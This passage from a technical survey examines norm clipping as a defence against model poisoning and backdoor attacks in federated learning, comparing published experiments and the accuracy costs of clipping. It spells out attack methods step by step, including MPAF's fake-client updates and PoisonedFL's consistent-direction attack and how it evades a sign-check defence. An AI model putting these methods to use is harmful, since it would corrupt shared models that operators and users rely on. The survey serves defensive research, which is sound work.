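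The main test used CIFAR-10 and a model that had already undergone clean training, with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so a single malicious client would take part five times on average. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over the ten rounds after the attack. A3FL is a 2023 attack that also optimises its trigger.

| Attack | Malicious clients of 100 | No defence | Bound of 1.0 | Bound of 0.1 |
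|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50 | 3.35 | 0.53 |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20 | 99.24 | 23.69 |
| A3FL | 5 | 100 | 100 | 79.36 |
| DOPA | 1 | 100 | 100 | 90.64 |

Clipping at 1.0 stopped Neurotoxin with ten malicious clients but made no difference to the attacks with optimised triggers. When the clients' data differed much more from one another, DOPA kept its 100% success at this bound, while A3FL fell to 13.26% with a single client. DOPA hardly affected ordinary accuracy. With clipping, accuracy was 0.03 percentage points higher under the attack than without the attack.

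Both bounds were probably tight enough to shorten most honest updates. Lycklama and colleagues' median-based bounds, from a smaller network trained on the same photographs, imply a median honest norm of about 1.3 to 1.9. If honest updates in Qin and colleagues' experiment were similar, a bound of 1.0 would shorten most of them, and a bound of 0.1 would cut them to less than a tenth of their length. At 0.1, honest corrections would be as weak as the attack, so the bound would mainly slow both. A3FL's results are consistent with this, since five malicious clients achieved within 50 rounds what one could not.

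DOPA's success at a bound of 0.1 is still surprising, because with equal weights and a server rate of 1, five malicious updates of that length move the model by at most 0.05 in total. The likely explanation is that the trigger works with little change to the model. Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA trigger to a model that no attacker had touched and that classified 92.21% of ordinary photographs correctly. The model gave the attacker's answer 50.38% of the time. Perhaps half of the reported success on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the trigger acting as an adversarial example rather than from a backdoor, and no limit on client updates could prevent that part.

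On Tiny-ImageNet, the trigger seems to achieve little unless malicious updates get into the model. DOPA's success rate there was 90.45% against clipping but only 0.88% against Krum, a defence that keeps just one client's update per round.

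## How many clients and rounds an attacker needs under a bound

An attacker that cannot boost its updates has to take part in training repeatedly. With clipping in place, its influence depends mainly on how often the server picks its clients, which may be very rarely in a federation of millions of phones.

### Counting appearances

Suppose the attacker controls 0.01% of all clients and the server samples 50 per round. Each round then includes 0.005 malicious clients on average, so one appears about every 200 rounds. Over 5,000 rounds the attacker gets about 25 appearances, though chance could make it anywhere from 15 to 35. At a server learning rate of 1, each appearance moves the model by at most $C/50$, so 25 appearances move it by at most half the bound $C$.

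The same arithmetic gives the limits for other shares.

| Malicious share of all clients | Malicious clients in a round of 50 | Total push, 500 rounds | Total push, 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | One every 200 rounds | 0.05 $C$ | 0.5 $C$ |
| 0.1% | One every 20 rounds | 0.5 $C$ | 5 $C$ |
| 1% | One every 2 rounds | 5 $C$ | 50 $C$ |
| 10% | 5 per round | 50 $C$ | 500 $C$ |

With $C = 3$, each appearance moves the model by 0.06. The 0.01% attacker would need about 16,700 rounds to reach a backdoored model at a distance of 5. The easiest of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoors, at a distance of 0.3, would take five appearances, or about 1,000 rounds.

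These figures assume that honest clients undo nothing, but the 0.01% attacker leaves them about 200 rounds to work on each push. If honest training again undoes a share $u$ of the accumulated distance per round and each appearance adds a push $a$, the distance can never exceed

$$\frac{a}{1-(1-u)^{200}}$$

when the appearances are evenly spaced. At $u = 1\%$, only 13% of a push is left by the time of the next one, and the total never gets above 0.07. At $u = 0.1\%$, 82% is left and the total can reach 0.33, just enough for the easiest word backdoor. A rare attacker therefore needs a change that honest data hardly contradict.

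### The case that clipping is enough

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers in real deployments can control at most about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. They base these limits on surveys and discussions among experts. The limit is higher for data poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to break into the training software.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for the lower limit mostly on the basis of cost. For Gboard, 0.01% of installations is 100,000 phones. An attacker could buy that many for about $25 each, or $2.5 million in total, but would then have to remove the security restrictions on every one. The attacker could also rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. Either way, the attacker would have to evade anti-malware services and keep the code working with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar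 and colleagues point out that a team able to do all this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control more than 10% of installations, but they could probably take over the server as well.

They tested untargeted attacks. Their model-poisoning attack, projected gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse:

1. The malicious client takes the global model and some ordinary data.
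2. It adjusts the model to increase the loss on that data, where honest training would reduce it.
3. It subtracts the global model from the result to get an update.
4. It rescales the update to a norm of exactly $C$, which it is assumed to know.

Against defences other than clipping, the attacker instead searches for the scaling factor that moves the server's aggregate furthest from the honest average.

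To poison data, the malicious clients pool their data and flip the labels, then add noisy copies to get more examples. More flipped data produces an update with a larger norm and a higher loss on ordinary data. In some tests the attacker had 50,000 poisoned examples per client, although Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the size of the average honest dataset a realistic maximum.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Malicious clients at 0.1% |
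|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Purchase | Types of shopper | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 5 |

With norm clipping, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets at every tested share of malicious clients up to 1%. The 0.01% results mean little on the two datasets with 1,000 clients, where that share is a tenth of a client. The 1% results are more informative because they cover 10 malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and 340 on FEMNIST. At 10%, the attacks lowered accuracy much more, and even data poisoning worked against clipping.

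In a longer test, the strongest model-poisoning attack ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the clients under the attacker's control. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, two defences that need more computation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that rules requiring more computation add little protection beyond norm clipping. A production round can have 5,000 clients, and at that size Multi-Krum's pairwise comparisons would take about 2,500 times as much computation as the norms. The extra computation also didn't reliably improve protection when the share of malicious clients was high. With 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

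The long test fits this conclusion less well. The same paper argues that untargeted attacks matter because an accuracy drop of a few percentage points can benefit a competitor and go unnoticed, since the provider doesn't know what accuracy it could have had. By that standard, a loss of just under 5% would be serious, and the more demanding rules prevented it.

### What the accuracy figures hide

The main results compare the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without an attack, so a model that trained well and then collapsed would still score well.

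This matters most for the paper's claim that even plain averaging is robust. Against plain averaging, the attacker can multiply its update by as much as $10^{20}$, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves observe that one such update stops all further learning. On FEMNIST, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients would be selected an average of 2.5 times in 500 rounds. The reported accuracy loss, which is 10 percentage points in the paper's introduction and about 2 in its results section, may therefore mostly reflect how accurate the model was before the attacker was first selected.

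Cao and Gong (2022) also object, in *MPAF*, that security concerns the worst case, and that a malicious client picked near the end of training can ruin a model that has no time to recover. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, the chance that one appears in the last ten rounds is about 5%. This objection is strong against plain averaging but much weaker against clipping, where a last-minute update moves the model by at most $C/50$.

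The results also cover only untargeted attacks, which honest clients correct more easily than they correct a backdoor on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though it has no effect as an untargeted attack. Wang and colleagues' backdoor for Swedish sevens got past clipping when only 0.33% of the selected clients were malicious, a share at which the untargeted attacks were nearly harmless.

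### Fake clients

Cao and Gong reply to the cost argument by arguing that an attacker can create fake clients instead of taking over real devices. Free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on one computer, and the attacker controls each of them completely. A fake client has no genuine data to train on, but it receives the global model whenever the server picks it.

Their attack, MPAF, needs nothing else. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

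$$\lambda\,(w' - w)$$

where $w$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, a million by default. The update always points towards the same bad model, so the attacker doesn't have to know the server's learning rate or its defence.

Cao and Gong added fake clients to a federation of 1,000 genuine ones. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. With 100 of them, or 9% of all clients, accuracy on the Purchase dataset fell by 32% even under a trimmed mean set to the correct number of fake clients. Sampling as few as 1% of the clients per round made little difference to the attack.

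They then combined clipping with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, using the same 100 fake clients. Without an attack or a bound, accuracy was 0.85. Under attack, the best accuracy at any bound was 0.68, at a bound of about 100. A bound of 100 is tighter than it looks because the server rate was 0.01, so under ordinary averaging the model could move by at most 1 per round. Tighter bounds narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mainly by making the unattacked model worse.

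This test is consistent with the results at small shares. MPAF used nine times the largest share of attacker-controlled clients at which Shejwalkar and colleagues found clipping almost fully effective, and they too found that attacks do damage at 10%. The disagreement is over whether an attacker can get that many clients into the system.

### Updates that agree across rounds

A later attack makes better use of the same access. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that the malicious updates in earlier attacks often cancelled each other out across rounds. In a test on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, more than 35% of the entries in MPAF's updates changed sign each round, switching between raising and lowering a parameter. MPAF always aims at the same model, so an entry can change sign only if the global model's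 value for that parameter has crossed the target value. Presumably the attack was overshooting, or honest clients were pushing the model back across.

The attack that Xie and colleagues propose, PoisonedFL, has no target to overshoot. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, the attacker picks a plus or a minus at random for every parameter and keeps these signs throughout training.
2. In each round, it takes the last change in the global model and subtracts an estimate of its own contribution. The sizes of the remaining entries show roughly what honest updates look like, and the attacker gives its own entries similar relative sizes.
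3. It scales the update to a multiple of the length of the last global change, at first eight times.
4. It checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If not, a defence has probably removed its updates, and it reduces the multiple by 30%.

The check in step 4 counts the parameters that moved the way the attacker wanted. If the attack had no effect, about half would move that way by chance. In a model with a million parameters, a count of 50.12% is statistically significant at the 1% level, so the attacker can detect even a slight effect without seeing anyone else's update.

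Steps 2 to 4 matter for defences that discard suspicious updates. Xie and colleagues found that multiplying the update by 100,000 worked about as well against clipping. The attack needs no knowledge of the task because almost any model stops working once it has moved far enough in a random direction.

In the main test, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 genuine ones, and the server sampled 10% of them per round. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the model misclassified under norm clipping. In the random-noise attack, the fake clients send enlarged noise with no consistent direction.

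| Dataset | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.33 | 2.67 | 31.02 | 90.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15.57 | 16.45 | 43.67 | 86.33 |
| Purchase | 8.26 | 9.04 | 26.02 | 70.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.99 | 34.67 | 90.02 | 90.02 |
| FEMNIST | 26.17 | 26.82 | 95.54 | 95.54 |

With the same number of clients and against the same defence, random noise had almost no effect, while PoisonedFL reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. Direction matters because updates in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, as the earlier example of fifty small updates suggested.

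PoisonedFL also worked with fewer clients, defeating clipping on CIFAR-10 with 60 fake clients, or 4.8% of the total. Multi-Krum withstood the attack at that share, as did FLAME, which adds filtering and noise to clipping. The more demanding defences again did better, though PoisonedFL defeated both on this dataset once it had 240 fake clients.

Xie and colleagues also tried defences designed for this attack. One limited the total distance between the initial and final models to restrict the cumulative push that per-round clipping still allows. It lowered the error rate, but not to a low level, because the attacker still controlled the direction of the movement. Another checked for clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round. The attacker evaded it by reversing the signs of slightly more than 8% of the entries, chosen at random, and making those entries tiny. This defence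 also requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

These tests didn't include attacker shares below 1% of the number of genuine clients, so they don't show what a consistent attack could do at 0.01%. An attacker with 4.8% of the clients can push the model as far in one round as a 0.01% attacker can in 480 rounds. Pushing in a consistent direction keeps the attacker's updates from cancelling each other, but genuine clients can still undo them during those rounds.

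### Which share is realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a well-run service would not let fake clients in. They assume that production systems use device attestation, in which a device must prove that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. An emulator should fail this check. If an attacker can still operate millions of fake accounts, they say, the provider should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning.

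This is a good answer for Google or Apple, which control the operating system, but not every operator does. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides the literature into attacks that compromise less than 1% of real clients and attacks in which injected fake clients make up more than 10% of the total. It accepts that Gboard and Siri can keep fake clients out. Applications built on third-party software may not be able to, and training a model on a social network's users would include its fake accounts.

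Mozaffari and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which an attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. This makes stronger attacks possible because the fake clients' data is close to genuine. They think this could happen with security cameras and Wi-Fi routers, since criminals already sell access to hijacked ones.

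More recent work has not settled on what share of clients to assume an attacker controls. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue for 1% to 10%, with clients chosen at random in every round. They object to experiments that guarantee the attacker a fixed number of the clients chosen. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round.

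The paper's second example is less convincing. It puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at only 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round. That figure is correct for one particular client, but an attacker who controls 10 of the 100 clients has a 67% chance of having at least one selected in any round, and so a 13% chance of having at least one selected in each of five successive rounds.

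Chen and colleagues found that attacks were less stable under realistic conditions and that several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model. They used plain averaging with no defence, so they did not test clipping. But they also ruled out boosting, and a bound set near the typical honest norm has little effect on updates of ordinary length. Their results may therefore roughly indicate how such attacks would perform under clipping.

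Papers that propose new attacks still tend to assume larger shares of malicious clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses 50 clients, of which 5% to 20% are malicious. *XFED* (2026) uses a more realistic population of 10,000 clients and selects 1% of them per round, but its malicious share ranges from 1% to 30%, and the attack gets stronger as the share rises.

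*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) is one of the few papers to test lower shares of malicious clients. It tested data poisoning and model replacement on a text task with 5,600 clients and found only modest differences between shares of 0.1% and 1%. For model replacement, this is expected if nothing limits the length of an update, because a malicious client then needs to take part in only one round. Under clipping, ten times as many malicious clients can push the model ten times as far.

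None of these ranges comes from counting malicious clients in a deployed system. The 0.01% estimate is a judgement about what share of clients attackers can afford to control, and its accuracy depends on how well the operator can tell real devices from fake ones.

### Small federations of firms or hospitals

An attacker needs far fewer rounds when the clients are institutions. A federation of banks or hospitals has at most about 100 members, and all of them usually take part in every round. One malicious hospital among 20 has a 5% share and doesn't have to wait for the server to pick it. In 50 rounds it can move the model by 2.5 times the bound, which would take an attacker with 0.01% of all phones 25,000 rounds. The honest hospitals also have no rounds without the attacker in which to repair the damage.

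It is much harder, though, to become a malicious member. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical here because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. A member that cheated would risk a lawsuit, and an outsider would have to break into a bank's systems and stay there throughout training. They distinguish this from recent large data breaches, in which intruders copied information but did not change the systems they entered. Xie and colleagues agree that such federations are harder to attack, since institutions often have to pass verification before joining.

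An attacker could more plausibly work through an institution's own customers or patients, who could supply false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this with 50 institutions, either spreading the malicious users evenly or concentrating them in a few institutions. Neither arrangement had a noticeable effect, even with plain averaging. When the malicious users were spread out, honest users at the same institution outweighed them, and when they were concentrated, the other institutions did.

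That result covers only false data and untargeted attacks. Clipping offers little protection against a backdoor if a member sends malicious updates, as Fenaux and colleagues showed with one malicious client in 20. A small federation therefore has to rely mainly on vetting its members.

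## What clipping costs in accuracy

A tighter bound limits attackers more, but a bound below the norm of honest updates shrinks those updates too. The model may then learn more slowly, converge to a different solution, or perform worse for some clients than for others. The server can make up for slower learning by running more rounds, but extra rounds don't help if clipping has changed the solution the model converges to.

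### Three clients and one parameter

A model with a single parameter $w$ illustrates these costs. Two clients have data centred at 0 and a third has data centred at 9. Client $k$, whose data is centred at $b_k$, has loss $\tfrac12(w-b_k)^2$. Each client trains until its parameter reaches its own centre, so its update is $b_k - w$, and the server averages the updates with $\eta = 1$.

Without clipping, the model reaches 3 in one round, which is the mean of the centres and the point with the lowest total loss. With $C = 1$, the model settles at 0.5, where the first two clients each send $-0.5$, the third client's update of 8.5 is clipped to 1, and the three updates sum to zero. For any bound up to 6, the model settles at $C/2$. With a bound of 6 or more, the model settles at 3, as it does without clipping, because the longest update at $w = 3$ has length 6.

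| Bound $C$ | Model settles at | Loss of each client at 0 | Loss of the client at 9 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36.1 | 36.4 |

At $C = 1$ the total loss is 35% higher than without clipping. The third client's loss doubles, while the other two clients' losses fall. Clipping cuts the third client's update to 2/17 of its length and leaves the others unchanged, so the model ends up at a weighted mean in which the third client has 2/17 the weight of each of the others. This would be the intended effect if the third client were an attacker trying to move the model to 9.

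Clipping also slows training in the example. If the model starts at $-20$, clipping shrinks all three updates to 1, and the model needs 20 rounds just to reach 0. The server could raise its learning rate $\eta$ to go faster, but this would increase the most that one attacker can push the model in a round, $\eta C/n$, by the same factor.

With more than one parameter, clipping can also change the direction of the average, even though it doesn't change the direction of any single update. The average of the updates $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ points 76 degrees away from the first axis. With $C = 1$, the second update shrinks to $(0, 1)$ and the angle falls to 45 degrees. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that clips the gradient of each training example. Each client clips without knowing the overall gradient,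 so the clipped average may point in a different direction from that gradient.

### When clipping does no harm

Clipping doesn't always shift the model. If the three centres were $-3$, 0 and 3, the clipped updates at the mean would be $-1$, 0 and 1, which still sum to zero.

It can even improve the result, because federated averaging has an error of its own. When clients train for many steps between uploads, the average of their separate best models need not be the best model overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, illustrate this with three clients whose losses are

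$$\tfrac12(w-4)^2, \qquad \tfrac12(2w-1)^2, \qquad \tfrac12(6w+1)^2$$

The total loss has its minimum of 9 at $w = 0$. If every client trains to convergence in each round, the unclipped model settles at $13/9$, because the average gives the third client no extra weight for its much steeper loss. A clipping bound of 1 moves the model to $2/3$ and reduces the total loss from about 52 to 18. If the clients take only one step per round, the unclipped model settles at 0, and the same bound shifts it to $1/2$.

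Zhang and colleagues also show that, for linear regression, clipped averaging can reach the best model under any fixed bound if the clients' learning rate and number of steps are chosen to suit that bound. Suppose the centres are at 0, 0 and 9 and each client goes only a sixth of the way to its centre. The updates at $w = 3$ are then $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and 1, and a bound of 1 changes none of them. Shortening the updates this way helps accuracy but not security, because an attacker can still send an update of length 1 while honest updates are a sixth as long as before, which is equivalent to loosening the bound sixfold.

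Some early privacy methods clipped the client's whole model instead of its update. This reduces accuracy much more, because the global model can then never be further than $C$ from zero. If all three clients had their centres at 9, a bound of 1 on the models would keep the global model at 1, while the same bound on the updates would let it go from 0 to 9 in nine rounds.

### A condition for convergence

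Training converges, in the sense used here, if the gradient of the average loss shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on how large it can remain when the server clips. Their result is simplest when each client computes its gradients on all of its data, so that its update doesn't depend on which examples it happens to draw. Let $s_{k,t}$ be the factor by which clipping shrinks client $k$'s update in round $t$,

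$$s_{k,t} = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\|d_{k,t}\|}\right)$$

and let $\bar s_t$ be the mean of this factor over all $N$ clients. Then, on average over the random choice of clients,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar s_t\,\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2 \ \le\ A_T + \frac{4G^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|s_{k,t}-\bar s_t\right| + R_T$$

Here $F$ is the average loss and $G$ is an upper limit on the length of any gradient. The term $A_T$ is the error of ordinary federated averaging and goes to zero over time with suitable learning rates. The term $R_T$ contains the squares of the same differences $s_{k,t}-\bar s_t$, multiplied by the learning rates.

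The factor $\bar s_t$ on the left represents the loss of speed. If clipping shrinks every update to a tenth, the guarantee is ten times weaker, and more rounds can make up for that. The sum on the right represents the shift, and more rounds don't reduce it. It disappears if

$$s_{1,t} = s_{2,t} = \dots = s_{N,t}$$

in every round. This means that either all updates fit within the bound or all have the same length. Clients can disagree about the direction without adding to this term.

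The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since clients centred at $-3$, 0 and 3 violate it, yet there is no shift. The inequality is also uninformative when the lengths differ a lot. For the clients at 0, 0 and 9 with $C = 1$, the factors at the resting point are 1, 1 and 2/17, and the clipping term is about $1.6\,G^2$, which rules nothing out because no gradient is longer than $G$.

Zhang and colleagues then derive a convergence rate with privacy noise, but they assume a clipping bound at least as large as the norm of the largest possible update, so clipping never takes effect. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) criticizes such analyses for avoiding the problem by assuming bounded gradients. It argues that without this assumption, clipping generally prevents convergence even if the server adds no noise. The criticism is reasonable, because even the quadratic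 losses above have unbounded gradients.

Researchers have since found ways to remove the shift altogether. In a technique called error feedback, each client keeps a running estimate $g_k$ of its own update and sends only a clipped correction:

$$g_k \leftarrow g_k + \text{clip}(d_k - g_k)$$

The server moves the model by the average of the estimates. For the clients at 0, 0 and 9, the model and the estimates stop changing only when the model reaches 3, the unclipped answer. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the guaranteed error of Clip21, a method of this type, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds without noise, so four times as many rounds halve it. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) adds momentum and claims fast convergence however much the clients' data differ.

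These methods were built for privacy and efficient training, and they would seriously weaken clipping as a defence, because an attacker can use them to regain the influence that clipping removes, just as an honest client with unusual data can. A malicious client can send a correction of length $C$ in the same direction every round. After 50 rounds its estimate has length $50C$, and the server applies all of it in each later round.

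### Accuracy without an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, with the images divided unevenly among 1,000 honest clients. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Clipping did not reduce accuracy in this comparison, but the bound isn't listed, and a bound larger than the norm of every honest update would give the same result by clipping nothing.

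To make sure that clipping had an effect, Zhang and colleagues first trained without it, recorded the average norm of the updates and set $C$ to half that average. They tested ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an older and simpler image network. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The figures for 1,000 clients come from Shejwalkar and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Network | Data across clients | Bound | No clipping | Clipping |
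|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | Uneven, 1,000 clients | – | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Even, 500 photographs each | Half the mean norm | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | Even, 500 photographs each | Half the mean norm | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Even, 50 photographs each | Half the mean norm | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | Even, 50 photographs each | Half the mean norm | 57.1 | 49.8 |
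| EMNIST digits | ResNet-18 | Even | Half the mean norm | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMNIST digits | AlexNet | Even | Half the mean norm | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| EMNIST digits | ResNet-18 | Two digits dominate | Half the mean norm | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| EMNIST digits | AlexNet | Two digits dominate | Half the mean norm | 95.6 | 92.0 |

The accuracy lost to clipping depends most on the neural network used. AlexNet lost up to 7.3 points and ResNet-18 at most 1.6. Zhang and colleagues plotted the update norms in round 16 and found that they differed less between clients with ResNet-18, which should make clipping less harmful according to their theorem. A further test with 1,920 clients fits this pattern. A plain two-layer network lost 7.4 points on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 did slightly better on EMNIST with clipping than without it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on four networks that differ in many other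 ways.

On EMNIST, clipping reduced accuracy more when the data were uneven, with each client holding about 230 images of each of two digits and about five of each of the others. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues call the clients with 50 photographs "non-IID", the usual term for clients whose data differ in kind, but those clients had the same even mix of classes as the clients with 500. The larger drops in accuracy there may come from clients having less data, so we can't infer from them how clipping affects accuracy when clients hold different classes.

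Recent measurements are scarce. In Fenaux and colleagues' 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, with eight of the 20 clients malicious, clipping gave the most accurate model of all the defences compared. Its accuracy was 86.30%, against 84.64% without any defence. Both models were under attack, however, so the difference combines any accuracy lost to clipping with the accuracy gained by limiting malicious updates.

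There seem to be no comparable measurements for federated fine-tuning of language models. The closest evidence is the next-word task in Andrew and colleagues' 2019 tests, but they trained a small model from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so honest updates might have smaller norms and be more alike. Clipping would then reduce accuracy less, but this is an untested guess.

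### Trading accuracy for protection

The trade-off between accuracy and protection is clearest in a study of peer-to-peer federated learning, which has no central server. Each participant trains its own model and averages its update with those of its network neighbours. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, simulated 60 peers that learned to classify EMNIST digits, each with 5,200 images and an even mix of classes. The attacker controlled 10% of the peers, chosen for their central position in the network. It planted a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern and multiplied its updates by ten.

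| Bound | Attack success | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | – |
| 0.5 or 1 | Approached 1.0 | Smaller loss |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Large loss |
| 0.05 | – | The model did not converge |
| 0.1 for neighbours, 1 for the peer's own update | 0 | Reached 0.96 |

No single bound stopped the backdoor without hurting accuracy. At 0.25 the model had already lost a lot of accuracy, and the backdoor still succeeded four times in ten. Syros and colleagues instead gave each peer two bounds, a tight one for its neighbours' updates and a looser one for its own updates, which it can trust. After 200 rounds the backdoor had disappeared, and accuracy was close to the 0.97 that the peers reached without a defence in a test with half as many attackers.

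The two bounds work partly because each peer relies much more on its own update. A peer in this network has 12 neighbours on average. If all updates are as long as their bounds allow, a peer's own update makes up at most one thirteenth of the average under a single bound, but almost half when the bound is 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for its own. A peer with 5,200 digits covering every class can probably train a good model with little help, so the method should reduce accuracy more when peers have less data or less varied data. In a test with uneven classes, it still stopped the backdoor within 100 rounds, but accuracy rose more slowly. A central server usually has no update of its own to weight more heavily.

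On CIFAR-10, tighter bounds for the neighbours again reduced accuracy more. Syros and colleagues also had to leave clipping off at the start. The peers began to improve only after about 50 rounds, once their models had become similar enough for averaging to help, and aggressive clipping could keep them from reaching that point. While clipping is off, an attacker can send boosted updates, but the test didn't examine this because its attacker didn't boost. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest training soon erases very early backdoors, which suggests that the risk may be smaller than it looks.

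Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, found a similar trade-off with a central server. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The single malicious client joined every tenth round and blended a faint cartoon picture into half of its photographs. It didn't boost its updates. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 97.5% of the time and accuracy was 78.1%. A bound of 1 gave no protection, while lowering it to 0.5 made the backdoor less successful but reduced accuracy significantly.

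### Is there a bound that stops the attack and spares accuracy?

Two studies found that clipping caused hardly any loss of accuracy on common inputs. Sun and colleagues used a bound of 3, and Lycklama and colleagues used 1.0 for digits and 5.0 for photographs.

These bounds reduced accuracy so little because they were larger than the norms of most honest updates, so clipping left those updates unchanged. Lycklama and colleagues used bounds that were at least 1.7 times the median norm for the digits and 2.7 times for the photographs.

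Fenaux and colleagues, however, write that a single malicious client can defeat clipping "for any functional threshold", and that a threshold small enough to stop that client would greatly reduce accuracy. Their attacker, like those in the two studies from 2023, used patterns that never appear in honest clients' data. The server therefore can't rely on honest clients' updates to undo the attack, and has to lower the threshold until it clips those updates too.

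The claim about "any functional threshold" goes further than the evidence. Fenaux and colleagues don't state the bound they used or report how a single malicious client fares at different bounds. The claim also depends on what counts as functional. Qin and colleagues' bound of 0.5 weakened a single attacker, and an operator who cared more about preventing backdoors than about accuracy might accept the loss of accuracy.

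A clipping bound somewhat above the typical norm of honest updates therefore barely reduces accuracy, but it mainly protects behaviour that honest clients' data reinforce. For backdoors that use trigger patterns or rare inputs, no study has found a single bound that stops the attack with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Who bears the cost

These accuracy figures are all averages, and an average can hide a large loss for a few clients. If one client in 50 lost 20 percentage points and the others lost nothing, average accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, which a study could fairly report as almost no effect.

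Clipping probably reduces accuracy more for some clients than for others. Clients with unusual data tend to send longer updates, so clipping reduces their influence the most, as it did for the client at 9. But none of these studies reports accuracy or loss for each client with and without clipping, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Lycklama and colleagues' attacks on rare inputs give a rough idea of how slowly a model learns unusual data under a norm bound. Their attacker took part in every round and needed 75 rounds to reach 50% success on the Swedish sevens and 500 on the Southwest planes. An honest client with equally rare images has to change the model in much the same way. Its correct labels are probably easier to learn than false ones, but it may take part far less often. A phone that the server picks once in 200 rounds would need 15,000 rounds to take part 75 times. If few other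 clients have similar data, training may end before the model has learned it.

Retraining part of the model locally might help such clients. Qin and colleagues had each client reset the last layer of the finished model and train it on the client's own data, which raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.1% to about 81%. They did this mainly to remove backdoors, and the model had been trained without clipping, so the gain for clients disadvantaged by clipping could be larger or smaller. An operator could at least check whether such clients exist by asking every client to report which of several accuracy bands it falls into, using secure aggregation to add up the reports without revealing any single one.

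## Clipping combined with noise, centring, filtering and repair

An attacker can still choose the direction of its clipped updates and repeat them every round, and a bound tight enough to stop this reduces accuracy. Researchers have therefore combined clipping with other defences. Some add random noise to the model or measure updates from a different reference point, while others discard suspicious updates or retrain the model on clean data.

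### A small amount of noise

A server can clip the updates, average them and then add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is too small for a reasonable privacy guarantee. They tested it with a clipping bound of 5, which alone had not stopped the attack when a malicious client took part in every round. Adding noise made the backdoor less successful and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly.

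The study gives no rule for choosing the amount of noise, and the amount it used is unclear. The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise on each parameter, but the figure gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.158, more than six times the value in the figure.

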